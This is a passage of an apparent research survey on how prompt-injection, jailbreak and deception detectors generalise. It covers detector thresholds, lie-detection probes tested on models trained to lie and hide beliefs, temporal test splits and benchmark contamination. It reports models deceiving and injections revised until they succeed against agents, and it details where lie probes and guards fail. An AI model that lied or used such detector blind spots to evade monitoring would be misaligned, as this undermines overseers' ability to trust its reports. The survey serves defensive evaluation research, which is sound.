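*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this on four prompt-injection detectors: three published ones and a general language model (Qwen2.5-7B) asked whether each text contained an injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset dataset, then ran the detectors at the same thresholds on other data. That data included BIPIA documents with a hidden instruction that hijacks the model's output, for example by telling it to answer in emoji or in another language.

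| Detector | Deepset attacks missed | Hidden instructions missed | Harmless documents flagged | AUC on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31.2% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 |

Qwen2.5-7B's problem is its threshold. Its AUC is 0.909, so it usually ranks documents with hidden instructions above harmless ones. But it scores documents lower overall than the short prompts in deepset, so a threshold chosen on deepset is far too high. At that threshold, the model flags almost no harmless documents but misses four out of five attacks. A lower threshold would catch more attacks with an acceptable number of false alarms. Changing the threshold would not fix ProtectAI-v2, because its AUC is below 0.5.

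A detector's threshold is easy to change. If nearly all the traffic from a new source is harmless, a developer can use a sample of it to reset the threshold for a chosen false positive rate, without any examples of attacks. This would not improve how well the detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs, and the developer would still need attacks from the new source to find out how many the detector misses.

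Biswas's thresholds are imprecise because deepset has only 399 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate depends on the four with the highest scores. He also emphasises that the detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. But for the three published detectors this follows from the thresholds, which lie between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that falls below them has a score close to zero.

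### From one kind of lie to another

Lie detectors have to generalise further than most detectors. Researchers worry most about a capable model lying to conceal its aims, but they cannot collect many examples of such lies, so they train detectors on lies that are easy to produce. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a widely used method for doing this. It presents the beginning of a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's reply, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be deceptive. The reply's words are the same both times, so a probe applied to the reply alone can distinguish the two cases only by how the instruction has changed the model's activations.

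Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out statements from the same dataset, three of the five had an AUC of 1.000. On two other datasets combined, the best probe had an AUC of 0.722.

The best AUC was 0.992 on the AI Liar dataset and 0.706 on Roleplaying. The combined AUC mostly reflects Roleplaying, which has 742 examples to AI Liar's 54. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that detectors did better on AI Liar because it has the same structure as the training data. The honest and deceptive examples in each AI Liar pair have the same answer and differ only in background information. In Roleplaying, the situation is the same and the answers differ.

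The paper's other probes followed the same pattern. Its best probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) had an AUC of 0.976 on held-out examples but 0.879 on arithmetic questions in the same template. A probe for high-stakes situations, trained on short synthetic prompts, fell from 0.993 to 0.774 on real conversations. Model size may also matter, since Apollo's own probe had an AUC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with a model almost nine times as large.

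*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo's recipe on ten deception datasets with another model, Gemma 2 9B. The AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. When they trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies within almost every dataset, but a probe trained on other data often separates them poorly. Some of that information may be shortcuts specific to each dataset, so 0.993 is not a realistic target for a general detector.

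Changing the instruction pair used to build the probes accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and changing the set of facts for only 2.5%. The researchers also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best of these probes for each dataset had an average AUC of 0.797, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and checked it on the other half, where it came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps if the developer knows in advance which type to expect.

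Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects lies and honest replies from open language models across several types of lie. In its tests, existing detectors systematically failed on some types, especially where the transcript alone does not show that the model is lying. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used its data in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to study what an outside auditor needs to detect lies. For types of lie that were in the training data, access to one layer of the model's activations provided most of the benefit. For unseen types, access to more layers did not always help, although a larger detector did.

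### Lies that a model learned in training

Most of these datasets contain lies that a model told because a prompt instructed or encouraged it to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also tested detectors on 13 models they had trained to lie. One model acts on the belief that the user is a woman, for example by choosing feminine word forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers retrained every detector for each model, except for a language model that acts as a judge.

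The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
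| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe has lost much of its ranking ability, but its AUC of 0.75 is still well above chance, whereas its balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely above chance. Much of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the team had set to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chatbot replies. Cooney and colleagues found another threshold problem when they replicated Apollo's original study. Correcting a discrepancy in the published code reduced the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

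"Trained" lies differ from prompted ones in both subject and origin. To separate the two effects, the team instructed models that hadn't been trained to lie to keep the same secret about the user's gender. Apollo's probe and the classifier based on unrelated questions were again near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or instructed. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training the model to lie weakened the probe's performance.

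### Does the model believe that its statement is false?

A person can usually tell whether a prompt is malicious by reading it. Lies are harder to label. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so the label depends on something inside the model. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may only learn to produce the sentence. It is not lying in either case, so a perfect lie detector would not flag the statement. If a test set labelled the statement as a lie, the detector's correct result would be scored as an error.

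The team examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Poor results on such models could therefore be due to incorrect labels as much as to bad detectors. Good results are equally hard to interpret, because a detector might be picking up some other effect of the training.

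Cooney and colleagues used a reasonable check for prompted lies. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing encouraged it to lie. For trained lies, they used models that reason in writing before answering, and kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected behaviour on tasks unlike those in training. Models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks in one version and 78% in another.

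This check introduces its own bias. A language model that read the written reasoning and judged whether the reply was a lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, far better than the other detectors. But the team had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie, so the test favoured this detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can test detectors only on lies they can confirm some other way, which may exclude the lies that matter most.

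### Can more varied training data close the gap?

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models that answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, then tested the probes on answers in different styles, such as a pirate's or an academic's. On the largest model (27 billion parameters), the probe's AUC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485 over eight styles. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUC on these unseen styles was 0.983 for the largest model and 0.979 for a smaller one.

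Only part of the improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 came from the varied training data. Kumar also changed which layer of the 27-billion-parameter model the probe read. At the new layer, a probe trained without any added styles already had an average AUC of 0.921 on the same four test styles. The added styles therefore account for 0.062 of the improvement, and the change of layer accounts for most of the rest.

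Even so, an AUC of 0.98 on unseen styles is far better than any of Fomin's remedies achieved on unseen datasets, most likely because Kumar's test changes much less. The model receives the same kind of instruction to lie about the same kind of question, and only the style of the answer is new. Every style also appears equally often with honest and deceptive answers, so style cannot predict the label, and training on several styles teaches the probe to ignore it. In Fomin's benchmark, most datasets have only one label, so training does little to stop a detector from relying on features that identify the dataset. A left-out dataset may also contain an unfamiliar type of attack, and reweighting the other datasets cannot supply examples of it.

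The same models and procedure produced Kumar's unseen styles, so they are not really an unseen source either. His original probes failed on a different kind of deception. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUC of 0.460 on role-play deception and 0.147 on a dataset of statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. The second score means that the probe usually ranked the honest statements as more deceptive.

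His probes may also be detecting something other than lies. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers in his main dataset may not be lies, because the model answered correctly despite being instructed to lie. The probes flagged these answers as reliably as the real lies. They seem to detect the instruction to deceive, which could be useful for some purposes but would not help with a model that lies without being told to.

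Varied training data alone does not seem to be enough. Each of Fomin's probes had already been trained on 16 datasets. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Kumar's data differs in that he varied one irrelevant feature while keeping it unrelated to the label. A developer could do something similar for prompt attacks by rewriting both harmful and harmless prompts in the format of each dataset. This should narrow the gap if shortcuts based on format cause it. If the gap arises because each dataset contains attacks unlike the others, the developer will need examples of those attacks.

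## What does a test on later data reveal?

People keep inventing new attacks, so a detector can encounter unfamiliar cases even if it stays in the same product. A temporal test set, which contains only later cases, measures how well the detector handles them.

### Building a temporal split

Researchers who build detectors of malware (malicious software) faced this problem early, because malware authors also change their methods constantly. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for testing such a detector, and they apply equally well to detectors of malicious prompts:

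- Every training case is older than every test case.
- In each test period, the safe and unsafe cases come from the same dates.
- The share of unsafe cases in the test is close to the share in real use.

The first condition requires a date for every case. The most useful date is when somebody used the prompt, but developers should also record when the attack first appeared. If people still use a March jailbreak in September, it belongs in September's test data, because the detector will have to handle it then. Catching it doesn't show that the detector can catch new attacks, so a developer should also report the result for attacks that first appeared after the cut. The test should use the most accurate labels available, even if they are more recent than the cases, because a moderator who reviews a March prompt in September may know more about it.

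The second condition stops a detector from scoring well by recognising when a prompt was written. If the harmless prompts in a dataset date from 2023 and the attacks from 2026, a detector could identify the attacks by the names of recent products. Mismatched dates can also lower the score, as in one experiment by Kan and colleagues, where they reduced a detector's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.30.

The third condition matters because the F1 score depends on the share of test prompts that are attacks. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts. If 10% of the test prompts are attacks, its F1 score is 0.71. If 90% are attacks, its F1 score is 0.89. So if the share changes from month to month, the F1 score can rise or fall while both error rates stay the same.

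Meeting all three conditions is hard, even with good data. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 32,187 prompt injections collected from live websites that an AI browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Each injection has a date, so a developer can train on those from before a chosen day and test on the later ones. Each attacked page comes with a clean copy, which meets the second condition. But half the pages in the benchmark contain an attack, far more than a browser agent would normally encounter.

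Another problem is that the team found candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of text patterns, so the benchmark contains no injections that both missed. These may include the newest kinds of attack, which matter most in a temporal test. Any developer who uses an existing detector to gather test cases from real traffic will have the same problem.

### Area under time

Once the split is in place, the developer divides the test data into weeks or months and computes a score for each. Kan and colleagues summarise these scores with a measure called area under time, or AUT:

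AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of (P(k) + P(k + 1)) / 2

N is the number of test periods and P(k) is the score in period k, such as the F1 score for that month. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring periods, then averages the results. A detector with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1.

Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.875, 0.725 and 0.50, so the AUT is 2.10 / 3 = 0.70. A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT but would be a much better choice for the fifth month. The developer should therefore publish the monthly scores along with the AUT.

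Kan and colleagues tested two published malware detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. Drebin is a simple linear classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. They trained both on apps from 2014 and computed F1 scores for each of the next 48 months. The table compares the AUT with the F1 score from ten-fold cross-validation on the whole dataset.

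| Detector | Cross-validation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The length of the test affects the conclusion. In an earlier study over a shorter period, the same group found that deep learning held up better than simpler methods. In this study, DeepDrebin was ahead in 2016 but behind in 2017 and 2018. The decline was uneven. Drebin's AUT recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and then fell to 0.14 in the fourth, so a test that ended in September would have missed its worst result. *McNdroid* (2026), a newer Android benchmark, also reports sharp falls in performance when detectors trained on apps from 2013 are tested on later ones.

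### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests jailbreak detectors in this way. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. Another 900 come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked these by hand. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. All the jailbreaks are general-purpose texts that a user can combine with any harmful request, and the team added a different request to almost every one.

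The team trained a detector on the first month of data by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. With the false positive rate at 0.1%, the detector's false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week. In one version, people supplied the correct labels for all the prompts so far. In the other, called self-training, the detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the team added them to the training data as if those labels were correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each version missed.

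| Detector | 0.1% false positives, whole period | 0.1% false positives, last month | 1% false positives, whole period | 1% false positives, last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 4.2% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% | – | 0.2% | – |

A developer who can tolerate ten times as many false alarms has a much smaller problem. The figures for the detector without retraining are imprecise. Its whole-period results had a margin of 2 percentage points either way over ten training runs, and its last-month results come from a single run. The difference between 4.2% and 5.5% could therefore be due to chance. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% is probably too large for that, but its exact size is uncertain. An average month has only about 2,000 harmless prompts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% in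 one month means two false alarms.

### When does self-training work?

Self-training needs a good detector to start with, because a weak one mislabels more prompts and is then trained on those wrong labels. When the team began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, self-training made the detector worse at a 1% false positive rate. The detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks without retraining, 2.5% with weekly self-training and 3.3% with monthly self-training. With human labels it missed 0.2%.

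Self-training also needs attacks to change slowly, as they did in this dataset. To test a sudden change, Piet and colleagues used GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that generate jailbreaks unlike anything in the dataset. The self-trained detector caught only 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts.

A second method did better on these, catching 59% and 40%. It looks for prompts that drew a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. This tests a jailbreak's effect rather than its wording. But it missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the self-trained detector did, so Piet and colleagues suggest using both. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that monitors the stream of attacks as a whole and signals when the stream has changed enough that the detector needs attention.

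The GCG and AutoDAN results also show a general limit of temporal tests, which cover only the attacks that people used in the test period. If nobody used automated jailbreaks in 2023, a good result on 2023 data is no evidence about them.

### How far can we trust the jailbreak result?

The dataset is partly a reconstruction. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks from the 76 suitable ones on JailbreakChat. Half the time they favoured those with the most votes, and half the time those whose votes were rising fastest. Votes reflect what visitors to one website liked, which may differ from what people used against chatbots.

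The 3,000 prompts use 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appears about 39 times on average, with different harmful requests. Many of the later test prompts probably contain a jailbreak that was already in the first month's training data. If so, the detector's miss rate on new jailbreaks was higher than the overall 5.5%.

The harmless prompts and the jailbreaks come from the same months but from different websites. A detector could partly rely on differences between the websites, and that shortcut would keep working as the attacks changed. This too would make the decline look smaller than it would be in a real product.

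Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. Chen and colleagues show how much such efforts can matter. When they tested recorded prompt injections on seven AI agents, the injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. They then let a program revise each failed injection up to 63 times, using the agent's responses as feedback. The success rate rose to 31% for the most resistant agent and 95% for the least resistant. These figures are for agents rather than detectors, but replaying old attacks against a detector also fails to measure how it would perform against attacks revised to evade it.

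The study's data are from 2023 and contain only attacks that fit in a single message. People now use chatbots differently (a problem for all predictions from old public chat data), and attackers can spread a request over several messages. The study is good evidence that a fixed detector can get worse within months, but it can't be used to estimate how fast a detector would get worse today.

### Earlier tests on comments and rumours

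Studies of online speech had already compared random splits with splits by date. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) used 256,173 reader comments that moderators at a German newspaper had accepted or rejected between November 2018 and June 2020. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months.

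The classifier trained on comments from the whole period had an F1 score of 0.632, and the one trained only on earlier comments scored 0.590. The gap was 0.04 in November 2019 and 0.12 in March 2020, when covid-19 brought new words and targets of abuse. In a second experiment, classifiers' F1 scores fell by up to 0.31 on later comments but by little or nothing on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest this is because news stories build on older ones, so later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary.

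*It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) made the same comparison on four datasets of rumours from social media. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning to recognise rumours, and the share of test posts with a near-copy in the training data.

| Dataset | F1, random split | F1, split by date | Near-copies, random split | Near-copies, split by date |
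|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 23% | 2% |
| Twitter 16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 30% | 7% |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 | 14% | 4% |

Near-copies account for little of the gap. Without the test posts that have near-copies, BERT was right on 102 of 114 Twitter 15 posts (89%) with the random split and 84 of 145 (58%) with the split by date. The gap more likely arises because a random split puts posts about the same event in both the training and test sets, even if their wording differs.

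Twitter 16 and Weibo also break the second TESSERACT condition, because their rumours and non-rumours come from different periods. Mu and colleagues therefore had to split each label by date separately. Models may have scored higher on the random split by using signs of a post's period to guess its label.

### What has the base model already read?

A detector built on a language model can break the first condition even if the developer splits the labelled data correctly, because the language model may have learned from text from the test period. Mu and colleagues point this out about BERT, which is newer than all four of their datasets.

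The same is true of the jailbreak study. Meta released Llama-3.2-3B in September 2024, nine months after the last prompt in the dataset, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of the jailbreaks in the test. The model had no labels for them, and the detector's performance still declined. The performance of a detector built in March 2023, on a model from that time, might have declined faster.

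The test period should therefore begin after the latest of three dates:

start of test > max(base model's training cut-off, last training case, last case used for tuning)

Suppose the base model's training text ends in August 2026, the detector's labelled examples end in May, and the developer sets the threshold on prompts from June. The test should use prompts from September onwards. If the developer later switches to a newer base model, the test has to start later too.

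A model's stated cut-off may be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a supposed cut-off of 1930 that could name the US president of 1936. Developers can check a cut-off by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text from successive months or years. *DatedGPT* (2026) used this method on a series of models with yearly cut-offs. The model with a 2020 cut-off became steadily worse at predicting text from after that year, as expected if the cut-off is correct.

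*DatedGPT* also found that having read later text inflated the models' performance at predicting stock returns from news headlines. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing a model trained only on text up to a given date with an ordinary model of similar size. This gives only a rough estimate of the inflation, because the two models may also differ in quality. The effect on safety detectors could be larger or smaller than the effect on financial predictions.

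Holzinger and Colletti (2026) found in *Drift Happens* that the performance of classifiers built on pre-trained models declined more slowly over time than that of classifiers trained from scratch. They attribute this to broader, more stable features, but pre-training on later data could also explain part of the result. One of their tests used school portraits from 1905 to 2013, and the pre-trained models had learned from large modern image collections. A classifier trained on portraits from the early decades was therefore built on a model that had already learned from later images.

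The cut-off rule leaves the developer with few later cases for testing a detector built on a recent model. If the detector misses 5% of 200 attacks, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 3 percentage points either way. The cases also lose their value once a newer base model has been trained on them, a problem that private test sets share.

### Why else might a score fall?

Performance can fall over time for reasons other than new attacks. Holzinger and Colletti distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a new jailbreak appears. In label shift, the share of each label changes. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, for example because a platform bans something it used to allow.

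Label shift can account for most of an apparent decline. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at identifying hateful posts in the later data, and GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. GPT-4o's training text runs to October 2023, later than all the posts, so outdated training data is not an obvious explanation. *Hatevolution* suggests that models rely too much on older meanings of words, but it does not try to separate the possible causes.

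The published scores allow a rough check. One model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post and seems to have labelled nearly everything harmless. Its score on harmless posts therefore implies that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 but only about 29% in 2022. GPT-4o's scores for 2017 imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 30% of the others. With those error rates and the 2022 mix of posts, its F1 score would have been 0.63, so most of the fall to 0.60 seems to come from the change in the mix. GPT-4o still caught about 80% of hateful posts in 2022, though it flagged a somewhat larger share of harmless ones. This calculation assumes that both models gave almost every post one of the two labels.

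Labels can change too. Justen and colleagues mention that a newspaper's managers may raise the threshold for rejecting comments, or that a new law may force moderators to reject more. A classifier that follows the old rules will then make more "errors" on the same comments. Even without new rules, people who label abusive language change their judgements between sessions, according to research cited in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). To check for this, a developer can have the same people label a mixture of old and new cases without showing them the dates.

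The product around the detector may also have changed. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful prompts from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. It kept the prompts the same and changed only the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. With some plausible dates, the share of harmful prompts that the probes missed rose from 2.4% to between 3.7% and 4.4%. A developer who saw this rise in a live product might wrongly blame new attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that changes in harmless traffic can also make a fixed threshold unreliable.

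Scores sometimes differ between earlier and later runs because the test itself changed. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of safety filters, checks its results against a run from about six months earlier. The earlier run used different scoring and test settings and, for some tests, slightly different cases, so any of these could explain a change in a filter's score. Rerunning the old cases with the current settings would help separate these causes.

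It also helps to train a new detector on recent data and compare it with the old one on the same recent cases. If both do badly, the cases may be harder or the labels less consistent. In the newspaper study, the classifier with some training data from the test months fell from 0.693 to 0.572, while the one without such data fell from 0.655 to 0.473. The later comments were probably harder to classify, although most of the first classifier's training data was old too. In the jailbreak study, the retrained detector missed only 0.3% of the last month's jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate, while the old one missed 5.5%. Those jailbreaks were not especially hard to detect, so the old detector probably declined because its training data was outdated.

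## Can a model be tested on prompts that are already public?

Many tests of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests use AdvBench, a public list of 520 such requests that has been online since 2023. A model built after that may have trained on these requests. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains published test items or close copies of them.

### How do public prompts get into training data?

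Developers train language models on text from across the web, where new benchmarks spread quickly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy them into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to exclude from training data. Restricting access to the original helps only partly, because the items can still arrive in a combined dataset or through distillation (training one model on another's output).

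Harmful prompts also enter a model's training data through safety training, in which developers show the model such prompts, often conveniently taken from public benchmarks, together with refusals. *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, a 2026 preprint by Wedd, reports that several open safety-training datasets pair AdvBench prompts with refusals. Detectors can be trained on public test prompts too. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists two public test collections among the detector's training data. Training on these prompts is fine, since developers should learn from every known attack, but using the same prompts later as a test is a problem.

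Removing a benchmark by name may not remove all of its prompts, because other benchmarks may contain some of them. Of the 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from another public collection. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a set of 330 harmful instructions drawn partly from earlier jailbreak benchmarks. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of language-model benchmarks in general, found that 38% reuse existing benchmarks or exams.

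Contamination makes a model look safer than it is by lowering its attack success rate without a matching gain in safety. The right response to every AdvBench prompt is a refusal, so the model only has to recognise the prompt, whereas on a mathematics benchmark it would have to memorise a different answer to each question. It may still comply with an equally harmful request that is worded differently.

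*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much contamination raised a small model's scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. One copy of the model was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy solved 53.3% of the benchmark problems on average, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model was contaminated.

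### What do canary strings and overlap searches miss?

A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can delete every document containing the code before they train a model. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the model can complete the code. If it can, it almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

A canary string keeps prompts out of training data only if developers choose to filter for it. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* points out that a test set protected by a canary string can still be downloaded. The string also gets lost when somebody copies the prompts into a forum post or a new dataset. A model may therefore have trained on the prompts even if it cannot complete the string. It may also have learned the string from a discussion of the benchmark that quoted it, without seeing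 the prompts.

In an overlap search, the developer looks for test items in the training data, usually by searching for shared sequences of words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that this misses paraphrases and near-duplicates. AdvBench requests are particularly easy to miss because most are a single sentence, and a reworded sentence may share no long sequence of words with the original. The search can also flag too much, such as a reading test item whose passage is in the training data but whose questions are not. Only people with access to the training data can run the search, so outsiders usually depend on what the developer discloses.

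Neither method shows how much the exposure changed the model's behaviour. A prompt on a web page probably has less effect than the same prompt paired with a refusal in safety training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies types of contamination by the safeguard that each one defeats, which is sensible because every safeguard misses some contamination. Researchers who cannot inspect the training data have instead compared a model's results on public prompts with its results on new ones.

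### Ten guards on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guards, which are detectors that screen prompts before a chatbot answers them. Young used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study, and reports accuracy on both sets for nine of the guards. The last column shows the estimated gap on harmful prompts alone, assuming that each guard passed the harmless new prompts at the same rate as harmless prompts overall.

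| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) | Gap on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | about 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | about 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | about 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | about 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | about 39 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | about 26 |
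| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | about 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | about 47 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | about 61 |

The last column matters because the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that approved everything would be right on 38.5% of the public prompts and 6.9% of the new ones, a gap of 32 points, without having learned anything from either set. LlamaGuard-3-8B comes close to approving everything. It blocked only 22% of harmful prompts overall, and nearly all of its gap disappears when the harmless prompts are left out.

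The gap remains for the three guards that did best on the public prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and about 30% of the harmful new ones. That difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, even with only 145 new prompts. Young suggests the cause is overfitting to public benchmarks, and possibly contamination, but accepts that the study cannot prove this.

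The intent of Young's new prompts is also much less obvious than that of the openly harmful requests in JailbreakBench. One printed example is a general question about how organisations protect themselves against a type of fraud. Young counts it as an error when a guard passes this question, but passing it may be the right policy for many products.

Young's results on older public prompts suggest that the kind of prompt matters a great deal. The ten guards together let through 46% of the prompts in a public dataset of jailbreaks that people used in 2022 and 2023, compared with 8% to 24% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a newer benchmark. They also let through 45% of prompts from another public jailbreak collection, which Protect AI used to train its detector. If exposure were the main influence, guards should do well on prompts that have been public for years.

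Young concludes that generalisation should be the primary measure of a guard. Buyers would learn more from a guard's miss rate on new attacks, reported with its false positive rate, than from the gap between its scores on public and new prompts. The gap is a poor measure of generalisation because a guard that guessed at random would have none.

### Can we subtract the difficulty?

Wedd ran a similar test on chatbots and tried to separate the effect of contamination from the difficulty of the new prompts. Wedd wrote the new prompts, 60 scenarios about robots and other machines, in March 2026 and kept them in a private repository. The public prompts are the first 60 in AdvBench. The table shows attack success rates.

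| Model | AdvBench | New prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 15.3% (9 of 59) | 98.3% (59 of 60) | 83.1 |
| Trinity Large Preview | 36.7% (11 of 30) | 88.1% (52 of 59) | 51.5 |
| Nemotron-3-nano-30b | 43.3% (13 of 30) | 76.7% (46 of 60) | 33.4 |

Wedd treats Nemotron's gap as the effect of harder prompts and attributes the rest of Qwen's gap, 83.1 − 33.4 = 49.7 points, to contamination.

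To see what this requires, write D for the part of a model's gap that comes from the new prompts being harder or different, and C for the part that comes from having trained on AdvBench. Then

83.1 − 33.4 = (D for Qwen − D for Nemotron) + (C for Qwen − C for Nemotron)

The result equals C for Qwen only if D is the same for both models and C for Nemotron is zero. Wedd has no direct evidence for either assumption. Nemotron's developer may also have trained on AdvBench, in which case the subtraction would understate the effect on Qwen. D could easily differ between the models, because one developer's safety training may cover requests involving machines while the other's may not.

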